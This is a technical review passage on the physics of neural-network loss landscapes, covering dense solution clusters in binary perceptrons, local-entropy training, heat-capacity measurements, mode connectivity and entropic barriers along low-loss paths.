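Some simple algorithms find solutions even though isolation ought to make learning very hard. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares the landscape to a golf course, where nothing on the ground points towards the next hole, and reports that standard Monte Carlo searches get stuck. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) list four simple algorithms that find solutions up to loads between 0.69 and 0.75. The running time of these algorithms grows almost in proportion to N, while that of simulated annealing, a Monte Carlo search with a slowly falling temperature, grows exponentially.

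To find out why, Baldassi and colleagues started random walks from solutions the algorithms had found, flipping one weight at a time and stepping only onto other solutions. The walks travelled distances of order N, so the algorithms had evidently found an unusual kind of solution.

For a solution W, let 𝒩(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from it in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy is

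S(W, d) = (1/N) ln 𝒩(W, d).

The Franz–Parisi potential measures the surroundings of a typical reference configuration, and for this model it shows that typical solutions are isolated. Baldassi and colleagues instead gave each solution a statistical weight of 𝒩(W, d)ʸ. At y = 0 all solutions count equally, and a larger y favours those with more neighbours. The exponent y acts as an inverse temperature, with minus the local entropy as the energy, because every solution has zero loss.

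Suppose one group contains exp(0.3N) solutions, each with exp(0.01N) neighbours at d = 0.01, and another contains exp(0.1N) solutions, each with exp(0.05N) neighbours at the same distance. For N = 1,000 and y = 0, the second group has about one part in 10⁸⁷ of the total weight. The groups tie at y = 5, where 0.3 + 0.01y equals 0.1 + 0.05y, and at y = 6 the second outweighs the first by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Completely isolated solutions have zero weight for any y above zero.

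At every load below capacity, the reweighted calculation shows regions so dense that nearly every setting of the weights close to their centres is a solution. Up to a load of about 0.77, the local entropy rises smoothly with distance. Above that load, the calculation breaks down at some distances, and Baldassi and colleagues suspect that the dense regions become cut off from one another. This would explain why the algorithms fail at a slightly lower load. However, the calculation relies on a simplifying assumption that does not hold exactly.

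Lowering the ordinary temperature cannot reveal the dense clusters. At zero temperature, the Boltzmann distribution gives every solution the same probability, so parallel tempering that sampled it perfectly would return isolated solutions almost every time, even though no known fast algorithm finds them.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of this picture. At low enough loads, a cluster of solutions connected by single weight flips stretches across almost the whole space. In the symmetric model, it reaches from one setting of the weights to its exact opposite. A fast algorithm finds solutions in this cluster by setting most weights arbitrarily and then fixing the rest in blocks, each by a majority vote among the patterns fitted worst so far.

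In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) call an algorithm stable if a tiny change to the patterns changes its output only a little. They prove that a stable algorithm that almost always succeeds almost never ends at an isolated solution. The proof covers every load, but no one has yet proved that an algorithm works at high loads. For the original model, Gong and colleagues give the highest load with such a proof as 0.1, far below the 0.75 reached in experiments.

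A solution with many neighbours may still lack a path to most of them. Barbier's *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026) calculates when the symmetric model has long chains of solutions, each very close to the next, whose two ends are uncorrelated. For κ = 1, these chains exist only up to a load of about 0.98, little more than half the capacity. Smaller clusters survive above that load, since Abbe and colleagues proved that at any load below capacity some cluster spans a fixed fraction of the weights. Solutions on Barbier's chains have few sums near the limits ±κ√N, and those in the middle of a chain have fewer than those at its ends.

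### A training objective built on local entropy

With continuous weights there is no exact count of neighbours, and the loss is rarely zero. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, therefore replaced the count with an integral over all nearby weights w′:

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′.

A neighbour contributes more if its loss is low and if it lies close to w, and γ determines how close. At the bottom of a basin with curvatures k₁, k₂ and so on, the integral gives

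−F = L + ½ Σ ln(kᵢ + γ),

plus a constant. This is the earlier free energy of a basin at T = 1, except that γ is added to every curvature, so a flat direction no longer makes the result infinite. Applied to the narrow basin A and the wide basin B, the formula prefers B until γ reaches about 50,000. Above that the integral covers so small a neighbourhood that only depth matters, and A wins.

Training maximises F. Differentiating the integrand with respect to w multiplies it by γ(w′ − w), so the gradient of F is γ(⟨w′⟩ − w). Here ⟨w′⟩ is the average position of a noisy copy of the network tied to w by a spring of strength γ. Entropy-SGD estimates this average with 5 to 20 Langevin steps and then moves w towards it. If w lies between a wide valley and a narrow one of similar depth, the copy spends more time in the wide valley, so w moves that way. In most of the experiments γ increased during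 training, so the search became more local.

Entropy-SGD's results were modest. It misclassified 7.81% of images in a standard set of small photographs, against 7.71% for SGD. On two text-prediction tasks it did slightly better than the usual methods with about half the computation. The theoretical argument that it should generalise better assumes that no curvature is close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and in one of their networks about 94% of the curvatures were close to zero. The noise they added to the copy also corresponds to a temperature of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the formula uses a temperature of 1. Minibatches add some more noise, but the experiments still test the local entropy only loosely.

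### Star-shaped sets of solutions

With continuous weights, one can also draw a direct path between two solutions and measure the loss along it. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) does this for a perceptron whose weights lie on a sphere and which accepts slightly negative scores. At low loads, the solutions form a star-shaped set. The direct path between two typical solutions crosses a region with errors, but solutions in a small group, called the kernel, have error-free direct paths to almost every other solution. Kernel solutions have large margins, meaning that even their lowest score is well above the required minimum.

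Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, looked for the same structure in a network with one hidden layer. Each of its 50 hidden neurons receives its own 20 inputs, so the network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 trainable weights. The patterns and labels are random. Zambon and colleagues sampled the weights with hybrid Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a random push, moves them across the landscape for a while as if they had mass, and then accepts or rejects the new position so that the samples follow the Boltzmann distribution.

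The first experiments used a load of 1.8, just below the point where gradient descent stops finding solutions, although solutions exist up to about 2.65. Separate gradient-descent runs ended at solutions with an overlap of about 0.6. At T = 0.018, sampling runs that started from these solutions stayed close to them. The loss is summed over 1,800 patterns, so this temperature corresponds to 0.00001 for the average loss. Above T = 0.18, the runs moved freely and no longer depended on where they started, but the network made some errors.

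Direct paths between gradient-descent solutions crossed a barrier at this load. To look for a way around it, Zambon and colleagues started a copy of the network from each of two solutions and penalised the pair whenever the distance between them exceeded the smallest they had reached so far. The copies met without crossing a significant barrier or making an error on any pattern. Their winding paths led inwards to a more compact region, where the loss was about 0.068, down from 0.085 at the start.

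To reach the middle of that region, they tied five copies to their common centre and gradually strengthened the ties. The centres from different runs had an overlap of about 0.90 and an even lower loss, but even the direct paths between them crossed small barriers. The low-loss set at this load is spiky. Gradient-descent solutions lie out along the spikes, and the centre is not flat. Samples at intermediate temperatures stayed away from the centre, which suggests it has too little volume to attract them despite its low loss.

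With far fewer patterns per weight, at a load of 0.2, sampling never froze. At most temperatures the loss still rose in the middle of the direct path between two samples, but at the lowest it dipped instead. This is consistent with calculations for very wide networks at a load of 0.1, where the solutions form a star-shaped set and typical low-temperature weights lie in its core. Direct paths between any two of these weights are free of errors. Annesi and colleagues found that SGD runs also ended in the core, rather than on the rays, in the simpler perceptron at low loads.

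### What the neighbours say about fragility

Solutions with equal loss can therefore have very different surroundings. Suppose the perceptron with 10,001 weights has to learn a new pattern whose score is −67, a typical value for a pattern it gets wrong. Flipping 34 of the weights that count against the pattern raises its score to +1. If training ignores the old patterns, these flips are random with respect to them and typically move each old score by about 12, up or down. In a typical solution, many old scores are close to zero, so the perceptron then gets about 74 of the 2,000 old patterns wrong. If every old score had been at least 50, the expected number of errors would be at most about 0.02.

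A test with weak noise could reverse the ranking of these two solutions. A single flip typically causes 16 errors in the isolated solution, so at low temperature its weights barely move. In the solution with high scores, many weights can flip at random without causing any errors, so its weights wander. Judged only by how far the weights move, the isolated solution would seem more stable, although it forgets far more when training moves on to something new. The better measure is how many errors the perceptron makes after its weights have moved a given distance, which is close to what local entropy captures. For language models, the local learning coefficient measures something similar using volume.

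Most of these results concern random patterns, which contain nothing to generalise from, but there is some evidence from real data. Baldassi and colleagues trained a multilayer network with about ten million binary weights on handwritten digits and found that its solution also belonged to a large connected cluster. Zambon and colleagues repeated their experiment on about 820 photographs of cats and dogs. The low-loss set was again spiky, with a broader centre and more irregular barriers. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of star-shaped sets in deeper networks, a finding related to the low-loss paths found in image classifiers.

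None of these studies tested fine-tuning by training a solution on a second task and checking whether it still got the old patterns right. The 34 flips above are random with respect to the old patterns, but fine-tuning data can resemble the old data and push the weights in the directions where a solution has few good neighbours. A count of good neighbours over all directions could then be high even for a behaviour that a short run of training removes.

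## A small classifier heated from its minimum: what heat capacity measures

With binary weights, one can flip a given number of them and count the new errors. Continuous weights have no natural unit of change like a flip, but one can add noise of a known temperature instead. Jules and colleagues tried this on a network small enough to run for a very long time. It has 883 weights, with three hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons, and it sorts 300 examples into three classes. Each example is a list of ten random numbers with a randomly assigned class, so the network can only memorise the classes.

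The team first trained the network with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, until the loss was practically zero. From there they ran Langevin dynamics, which moves the weights w by the rule

wₛ₊₁ = wₛ − η∇L(wₛ) + √(2ηT) ξₛ,

where s counts the steps, η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and ξₛ is a fresh list of normal random numbers, one for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss quickly rises and then fluctuates around a level that depends on T. It does not depend on η, which only sets how finely the computer divides up time.

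### What a quadratic minimum would do

Suppose that the loss near the minimum is L = ½k₁x₁² + ½k₂x₂² + …, where xᵢ is the displacement in direction i and kᵢ is the curvature there. The Boltzmann distribution then splits into one factor for each direction, exp(−kᵢxᵢ²/2T), which is a normal distribution with variance T/kᵢ. The average of ½kᵢxᵢ² is therefore ½kᵢ × T/kᵢ = T/2. The curvature cancels because the weights move less in a steep direction but climb faster when they do move. A direction with no curvature adds nothing. If N_c directions are constrained, the average loss is

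⟨L⟩ = N_c T/2.

Physicists call this equal sharing equipartition. The heat capacity, the rate at which the average loss rises with temperature, is then N_c/2 at every temperature, so one can count the constrained directions without calculating their curvatures. *Learning Capacity* (2023) applies the same idea with the number of training examples as the inverse temperature. The result is half the number of weights if every direction is curved, and less if some are flat.

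A quadratic minimum has other testable consequences. The loss is a sum of N_c squared normal variables, so it follows a Gamma distribution with mean N_cT/2 and standard deviation T√(N_c/2). With 40 constrained directions, the mean would be 20T and the standard deviation about 4.5T. The curvatures would be the same at every temperature, and so would the time a displacement of the weights takes to decay, which is 1/k in a direction of curvature k.

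### What the heated network did

The loss behaved as if the minimum were quadratic. Its mean and standard deviation rose in proportion to T over several orders of magnitude, and a Gamma distribution fitted its fluctuations. The temperature that Jules and colleagues inferred from the fit matched the one they had set. N_c was between about 20 and 60, and slightly lower at higher temperatures, so more than 800 directions seemed effectively flat.

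The motion of the weights did not fit. Jules and colleagues measured how long it took for the loss's correlation with its earlier value to fall by half. This time was proportional to 1/T and varied by four orders of magnitude. They also calculated the curvatures at 1,000 points along the weights' path and found that they rose in proportion to T.

Multiplying the correlation time by T gives a squared distance, and this distance was the same at every temperature. To find out what the distance meant, the team removed the gradient from the rule and let the weights move randomly away from the minimum. The loss hardly changed until the weights had moved about that far, then rose by orders of magnitude over a short stretch. A parabola has no such special distance, since doubling the displacement always multiplies the rise by four.

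The method works only within a window of temperatures. Below it, the loss fluctuates so slowly that no run is long enough, so Jules and colleagues kept only temperatures at which the run lasted at least 100 correlation times. Above it, the loss swings by orders of magnitude within a few steps. The starting point also matters. When runs started from random weights, without the training phase, the loss never settled, and its late values grew with temperature only as T^0.22.

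Those unsettled runs from random weights weaken one of the checks for equilibrium, because they passed it too. In equilibrium, the variance of the loss equals T² times the heat capacity, and Jules and colleagues cite agreement with this relation as evidence that the heated network had equilibrated.

### Exponential walls

The explanation lies in the loss function. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, this equals ln(1 + exp(f)), where f is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one. For a well-classified example f is very negative, and the loss is close to exp(f). If f changes roughly linearly with the weights, one direction in weight space moves the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches, straight towards the example. Along it the loss is

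ℓ(x) = B exp(ax).

The loss ℓ is practically zero on one side and rises exponentially on the other. The Boltzmann factor exp(−ℓ/T) is close to 1 where ℓ is well below T and close to 0 where ℓ is well above it, so the weights move freely over the flat part and turn back where the loss is about T.

If T goes up tenfold, the turning point moves up the wall by ln 10/a, or 2.3/a, to where the loss is ten times as high. The second derivative of the exponential is a²ℓ, so the curvature there is also ten times as high. The distance over which the loss grows by a factor of 2.7 remains 1/a. Weights diffusing at temperature T take about 1/(a²T) to cover that distance, so they move more slowly at lower temperatures. The average loss still rises almost in proportion to T, as it would in a parabola.

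However, the wall changes what the heat capacity measures. In their model, Jules and colleagues cut off the flat part at a distance x* from the origin, where the decision boundary would run into another example. With a = B = 1 and x* = 20, their formula gives an average loss of about T/17 at T = 0.1. The heat capacity is then about 0.055, compared with 0.5 for a quadratic direction. It is low because the weights spend most of their time on the flat part and only occasionally touch the wall.

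In this picture, the heat capacity of a network is roughly the number of examples whose walls the weights are touching at any moment. Measurements by Jules and colleagues support this. They estimated that 10 to 30 of the 300 examples contribute appreciably to the loss, which is about N_c/2, the heat capacity. They interpret N_c as the number of constrained directions, but the shape of the loss fluctuations can't confirm that, because the total loss from many independent walls, each rarely touched, also has a Gamma distribution. It may be safer to treat N_c only as twice the heat capacity.

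The exponential walls come from the cross-entropy loss. With squared-error loss, a network that fits every example sits in an ordinary quadratic minimum, according to the same team's calculation. Liu and colleagues relied on equipartition to convert the slope of GPT-2's loss into a count of 5 million steep directions. Exponential walls also make the loss rise in a straight line, so the straight line is weak evidence for that count. GPT-2 never predicts its text perfectly, so its walls may have some other shape, and measuring curvature at several noise levels would help determine it.

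Curvature at the bottom of a minimum is therefore a poor guide to the effect of larger disturbances, which matters for fine-tuning. With a loss of 0.000001 and a wall with a = 1, for example, the curvature is also 0.000001. The approximation that worked for short moves, half the curvature times the squared distance, predicts that a move of 10 towards the wall raises the loss by 0.00005. The loss actually rises by 0.022, more than 400 times as much. A useful test would have to be hot enough to move the weights about as far as fine-tuning does.

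Even then, training that heads straight for a wall can reach it with a far shorter move than noise needs, because a random displacement in 883 dimensions typically has only about a thirtieth of its length along any given direction.

### Peaks in the heat capacity

A constant heat capacity is what one expects inside a single basin. When two basins compete, it has a peak. In the example of narrow basin A and wide basin B, each has 10 quadratic directions and so a heat capacity of 5 on its own. If B holds a share p of the probability, the average loss is 5T + 0.01p, because B's minimum is higher by 0.01. Differentiating with respect to T gives

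C = 5 + p(1 − p)(0.01/T)².

At the crossover temperature of 0.00043, p is one half and C is about 138. At 0.0003 and at 0.0006, C is no more than 5.5. The peak marks the temperature at which the weights switch from being mostly in one family of solutions to being mostly in another. It appears only if the weights cross between the basins during the run. A run that stayed trapped in basin A would give a C of 5 at every temperature.

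Chemists have long used such peaks to find the temperatures at which a cluster of atoms melts or changes its structure. David Wales, a chemist at Cambridge, and his collaborators applied the method to neural networks. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, trained small networks to predict which of four arrangements a cluster of three atoms would settle into. They collected as many minima of the loss as they could find: 162 for a network with three hidden neurons, and 19,045 for one with six. They treated each minimum as a quadratic basin, added up the Boltzmann weights, and calculated the heat capacity without simulating any noise.

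The smallest network's heat capacity had three peaks. The first, at T ≈ 0.2, came from competition between the two lowest minima. The second, at T ≈ 9, appeared only when the sum included the lowest 124 minima. The third, at T ≈ 20, depended on a single minimum with one very small curvature, and Ballard and colleagues point out that the quadratic approximation breaks down there. The two peaks at higher temperatures probably matter little. Guessing among four outcomes gives a loss of only ln 4, or about 1.4, so at those temperatures a network that fit its data would be only slightly more probable than one that guessed.

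Chemists use a disconnectivity graph to show the barriers between minima, which the heat capacity does not measure. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) explains the method, which sets a threshold for the loss and groups two minima together if a path joins them without going above it. Lowering the threshold step by step splits the groups, which gives a tree. Each branch ends at the loss of one minimum, and two branches join at the height of the lowest pass between them. A single trunk with short side branches is called a funnel, and a search in such a landscape usually finds the bottom easily. Several long branches mean competing solutions with high barriers between them.

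Ballard and colleagues found a single funnel for a network of about 8,000 weights trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. All its minima had similar losses and misclassified between 13.3% and 16.2% of the test images, but they fell into groups, each with its own characteristic mistakes. In *On the capacity and superposition of minima*, Niroomand, Morgan and colleagues (2022) likewise found that different minima specialise in different aspects of a task, and they combined several to build a better classifier.

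*Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Niroomand and Wales, 2023) examines the weights of a small network that detects credit card fraud. The minima in the same funnel as the lowest one had nearly identical values for three weights, all attached to the same input. Randomly permuting these three weights lowered the best score from about 0.95 to 0.76 (on a scale where guessing scores 0.5), while permuting three randomly chosen weights lowered it only to about 0.9. The shared weights therefore provide a clue to what the solutions in a funnel have in common, and neither the loss nor the heat capacity can provide one.

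Since nobody can list the minima of a large network, an alternative is to measure the density of loss g(L), the volume of weight space per unit of loss. Its logarithm, the entropy S(L), determines how the loss behaves in equilibrium at every temperature.

Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, measured entropy as a function of loss for a nine-weight network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. They drew weights at random and checked the result with Wang–Landau sampling. The entropy peaks at losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which correspond to getting none, one, two, three or all four of the possible input pairs wrong. Very little of the volume of weight space lies between these peaks. The highest peak is near 0.5 because there are six ways to choose two wrong answers out of four.

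Where S has a dip between two peaks, two separate values of the loss can both be likely at some temperature, and the average loss jumps from one to the other as T changes. Yang and colleagues interpret these dips as first-order phase transitions, the class that includes melting, and suggest that they slow down learning. In their training run, the loss hovered around 0.25 for tens of thousands of passes through the data before it dropped. This plateau is not clear evidence of such a transition, because all four outputs were then close to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 without any answer being clearly wrong. The smaller peaks faded with more hidden neurons, yet a network with 18 hidden neurons got through this early phase no faster than one with two. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, had already measured the same kind of curve for binary networks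 of various sizes and depths, with both real and synthetic data.

### Tests on larger networks

The heated classifier was a single small network with random labels. Jules and colleagues leave structured data and other architectures to later work, some of which has since been done.

Zambon and colleagues sampled a 1,000-weight network with random labels and found that its average loss rose as T to the power 0.989 over a thousandfold range of temperature, very close to the linear rise that equipartition predicts. Yet in that range the weights moved freely and their positions stopped depending on where they had started. At the top of the range, the network misclassified about 30% of its patterns. A steady heat capacity therefore doesn't prove that a network has stayed near the minimum where it started.

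Structured data can produce a jump. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) sampled networks with up to 1,006,110 weights. Its method measures the noise minibatches already produce and adds only enough to reach the chosen temperature. In the smallest network, with 11,160 weights, its averages were within about 2% of those from a slower method that uses all the data.

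The task was to recognise noisy copies of ten random templates. In the largest network, the average loss rose suddenly at T ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷. At half that temperature, the network misclassified 1.4% of its training examples but 17% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the noise. Just above the jump, the error on new examples fell to 11.3%, close to the lowest achievable error of about 10%, which is not zero because some noisy copies resemble the wrong template. Ordinary training with Adam reached 11.2% but then began to overfit, whereas the sampled network's error stayed steady while the temperature was held fixed. The jump also happens to lie almost exactly at T = 1/P, the temperature of the Bayesian posterior, where P is the number of training examples (about 5 million).

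The memorising solutions in this experiment are deeper but occupy less volume, so they become less favoured as the temperature rises. This is the competition between basins A and B in a network of realistic size, and here the solutions favoured at the higher temperature also generalise.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, seem to change more gradually when heated. In *Sampling weights at intermediate temperatures is optimal*, Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana (2026) trained networks to fill in missing amino acids in artificial protein sequences. A feedforward network with 174,000 weights had a sharp peak in its heat capacity. Two transformers, with 44,000 and 169,000 weights, had only broad peaks, and the larger one's was no sharper. In all three networks, the error on new sequences was lowest at 1.1 to 1.3 times the temperature of the peak. The larger transformer behaved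 similarly on most of ten families of natural proteins, but for three families the best temperature was far below the peak.

Ghiringhelli and colleagues say they cannot yet determine whether much larger transformers also lack a sharp transition. If the larger models do lack one, there may be no single temperature at which one kind of solution replaces another. A temperature scan would then have to track a particular behaviour as it fades, because the total loss would not clearly show when it disappears.

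## Image classifiers: low-loss paths with entropic barriers

If the loss stays level along a path out of a solution, only the path's narrowness or length can keep noise from moving the weights along it. Image classifiers are useful for studying this because researchers have found such paths between trained networks and measured how narrow they are.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained networks of many designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For each design, they compared ten solutions trained from different random starting weights. In the larger designs, no two solutions shared more than 70% of their mistakes on test images.

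The nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics, can find a low-loss path between two solutions. It starts with copies of the network placed along the straight line between them. Each copy then moves downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the path, so it cannot slide back to either end. Where the loss between neighbouring copies is still too high, the program inserts another copy. In one typical case, the highest loss on the path fell by a factor of five in the first four rounds and halved again soon afterwards, and after 14 rounds no large bump remained. Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network. The method gives only an upper limit on the barrier, because a path with a lower barrier may exist.

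On the finished paths, both training and test loss stayed close to their values at the ends, though the test error rose slightly. Garipov and colleagues independently found the same thing, which researchers now call mode connectivity. Part of the ridge on the straight line between two solutions comes from the arbitrary order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so two similar networks can have very different lists of weights. *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, by Ito, Yamada and colleagues, describes earlier work that found straight low-loss paths after reordering the neurons, but only in very wide networks, such as one 32 times its usual width.

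The loss therefore does little to stop a network from moving between solutions, yet training rarely follows these paths. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to the loss on either side of the path, which rises more steeply towards the path's middle.

### The entropic force

Their simplest model is a valley with a level floor. The coordinate y runs along the floor and x across it, and the loss is

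V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²,

where g(y) is the curvature of the walls at y. Along the floor, where x = 0, the loss is zero everywhere, so without noise nothing would push the weights either way.

At temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution is proportional to exp(−g(y)x²/2T). The probability of being at a given y, wherever the weights are across the valley, is the integral over x:

p(y) ∝ ∫ exp(−g(y)x²/2T) dx = √(2πT/g(y)).

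This is proportional to exp(−½ ln g(y)), the same distribution that the weights would have if they moved in one dimension on a loss of

V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y).

The force can also be worked out directly. The slope of V along y is ½g′(y)x², and the average of x² is T/g(y), so the average force is −(T/2) g′(y)/g(y). Noise keeps the weights a little way up the walls, and from there the ground slopes down towards the part of the valley where the walls are gentler. Physicists call this an entropic force. (Di Carlo and colleagues print the effective loss as T ln g, because a factor of ½ drops out of their force equation. The mechanism is the same, but their version doubles every barrier.)

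In a large network, small changes in curvature across many steep directions can add up to a large barrier. Suppose the loss is constant along a path, but 1,000 steep directions each gain 10% in curvature between the end of the path and its middle. The barrier is then 1,000 × (T/2) × ln 1.1, or about 48T, and the probability density is lower in the middle than at the end by a factor of exp(48), or about 10²¹.

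The temperature cancels from that factor because the barrier is proportional to T. Cooling therefore slows escape much less when the barrier is entropic than when it is in the loss. In the earlier example of narrow basin A, cutting the temperature from 0.004 to 0.001 raised the escape time from 9,000 steps to 30 billion. With a purely entropic barrier, the same cut would make escape only four times slower, because the weights would diffuse more slowly but the factor would stay the same.

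### Curvature along the paths

To look for such barriers, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several copies of the image classifier Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10 and connected them with paths found by the nudged elastic band method. They measured the largest curvature at points along each path and estimated the sum of all the curvatures. Both rose steeply away from the ends. For one path, they also used 1,024 training images to estimate the largest few curvatures, and found that these all rose together.

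Lower loss does not seem to fully explain the rise in curvature along the path. Curvature in neural networks often rises as the loss falls, and the loss was often slightly lower inside the path than at its ends. But the loss dropped only between the first and second copies on the path and then stayed roughly constant, while the curvature kept rising.

These measurements do not give the height of the barrier in units of T. With equal noise in every direction, the height depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, which can change very differently from the sum of the curvatures themselves. If the curvature doubled in ten very steep directions, the barrier would be only about 3.5T, and the weights would cross it fairly often. If the curvature instead rose by 10% in 1,000 directions, the total curvature might rise far less, yet the barrier would be 48T. All the measured curvatures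 shift upward, which suggests that many directions contribute to the barrier, but a full count would have to include the small curvatures too.

A second experiment tested the force directly. Di Carlo and colleagues placed a network partway along a path and trained it with plain SGD, moving it back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, because the weights need time to spread up the walls. The network moved back to the nearer end, and took longer when it started deeper inside the path. The loss is slightly higher close to the end than inside, so the network moved uphill there, which an ordinary slope in the loss cannot explain.

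The weights slid back faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, even after the team allowed for the longer steps that a larger learning rate produces. Both changes raise the effective temperature. The time to slide back grew roughly exponentially with the batch size B, whereas a force proportional to 1/B would by itself make it grow only in proportion to B. The rise in loss near the end may explain part of the difference. An entropic force that shrinks with batch size eventually becomes too weak to push the weights up a fixed slope, and the time increases ever more steeply as the batch size approaches that point.

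Adam and SGD with momentum produced a stronger effect than plain SGD. Some of the difference may come from a higher effective temperature. According to Huang and Deng, a momentum setting of m raises the effective temperature by a factor of 1/(1 − m), which is 10 at the common setting of 0.9.

When the networks were not regularly returned to the path, they wandered off in other directions. The experiment therefore demonstrates a force along one chosen path, but not that an unconstrained network would return to its starting solution. Di Carlo and colleagues also acknowledge that a vast number of low-loss paths connect any two solutions and that their method samples these paths in a biased way. A longer path with gentler walls could have a much lower entropic barrier. They found similar curvature profiles on straight paths located by a different method, which makes it less likely that the nudged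 elastic band alone produces the effect.

### Splitting one training run in two

The straight paths come from an experiment that Frankle and colleagues designed in 2020. One trains a network for k passes through the data, makes two copies, and trains each to the end with the examples in a different random order. The straight line between the final networks crosses a high loss barrier if the copies separate early, but the barrier disappears if they separate later, even when most of the training is still to come.

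Di Carlo and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, measuring both loss and curvature along the line. For each quantity, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. The loss had the larger ratio when the networks split early. When they split late, the loss was nearly level, but the curvature still peaked in the middle. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 with both ResNet-20 and the much deeper ResNet-110.

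The paper concludes that loss barriers determine early on which broad region a network ends up in, and that entropic barriers matter more for its final position within that region. The first half is well supported, but the second depends on comparing two ratios with different meanings. How well a loss barrier confines a network against noise depends on the barrier's height divided by the temperature T, and the ratio of the largest curvatures does not provide a comparable measure. The bump in curvature outlasts the loss barrier, but the experiment does not establish that the bump is high enough to confine the network.

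*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, the abstract of an invited talk at ICML 2026, also describes forked training runs. It reports a theoretical analysis in which curvature plays a critical role in the height of loss barriers, so loss barriers and entropic barriers may be less independent than the splitting experiment suggests.

Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that entropic barriers might stop networks that generalise from moving towards solutions that merely fit the training images, but they did not test this in their experiments.

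### Does curvature mean anything?

The rescaling objection to arguments from flatness also applies here. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling neighbouring layers can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp.

The smallest example has two weights and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every setting with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, which multiplies the input by 1. The curvature across the valley of solutions is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1). Predicting how well a network generalises from its curvature would therefore produce two different predictions for the same function.

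Di Carlo and colleagues reply that they are explaining how the weights move, and SGD updates the actual weights. If the weights are at (10, 0.1), the walls are steep there, whatever function the network computes. That is a fair answer for entropic forces, but part of the rise in curvature along a path may still come from badly balanced layers. If so, a path through better-balanced versions of the same functions would have a lower barrier.

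Noise also removes much of the freedom to rescale. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that to a first approximation SGD with learning rate η follows the slope of a modified loss,

L(w) + (η/4) ⟨|∇L_B(w)|²⟩,

where ∇L_B is the gradient from one minibatch and the brackets mean an average over minibatches. Suppose that the labels in the two-weight example contain random errors, so the minibatch gradients never vanish. Their average squared length is then proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). The original loss is the same at both points, but the added term pushes the weights towards (1, 1).

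Ziyin and colleagues prove that the added term removes almost every continuous symmetry of this kind, leaving only those that preserve the overall size of the weights, though swapping neurons still changes nothing. They also give evidence that the term matters in practice. When they cut the learning rate of a ResNet-18 after 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, its gradients grew, as one would expect if the higher learning rate had been keeping them small. The curvature of a network trained with SGD is therefore less arbitrary than the objection implies, at least while its minibatch gradients are nonzero.

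### Where minibatch noise stops behaving like heat

The figure of 10⁻²¹ depends on the assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, but minibatch noise varies with both. Huang and Deng report that in many networks it is strongest in the steepest directions, though its strength matches the steepness only approximately.

Suppose the temperature across the valley in the valley model is proportional to the curvature there, so that T = c × g(y), with c proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average of x² is T/g(y), which equals c, so the average force along the floor is −½c g′(y). The effective loss is therefore ½c g(y) instead of (T/2) ln g(y). This agrees with the term that Ziyin and colleagues add to the loss.

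The weights still slide towards gentler walls, but the force now depends on the sum of the curvatures, so a few very steep directions can dominate it. The curvature along the floor is close to zero, so there is also hardly any noise in that direction. Little then pushes the weights back up the effective slope, and there is no single temperature to divide the barrier by. The projected training is consistent with either version. Telling them apart would require comparing the speed of sliding with both the sum of the curvatures and the sum of their logarithms.

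When noise varies with place and direction, the weights may never reach equilibrium, in which every move between two places is as frequent as the reverse move. Huang and Deng explain that SGD can instead settle into a state where the probabilities stop changing but the weights keep circulating, somewhat like water in a stirred cup whose level stays constant. The Boltzmann formula does not describe such a state, so free energy computed from the loss and an effective temperature may not predict where the weights are most likely to be.

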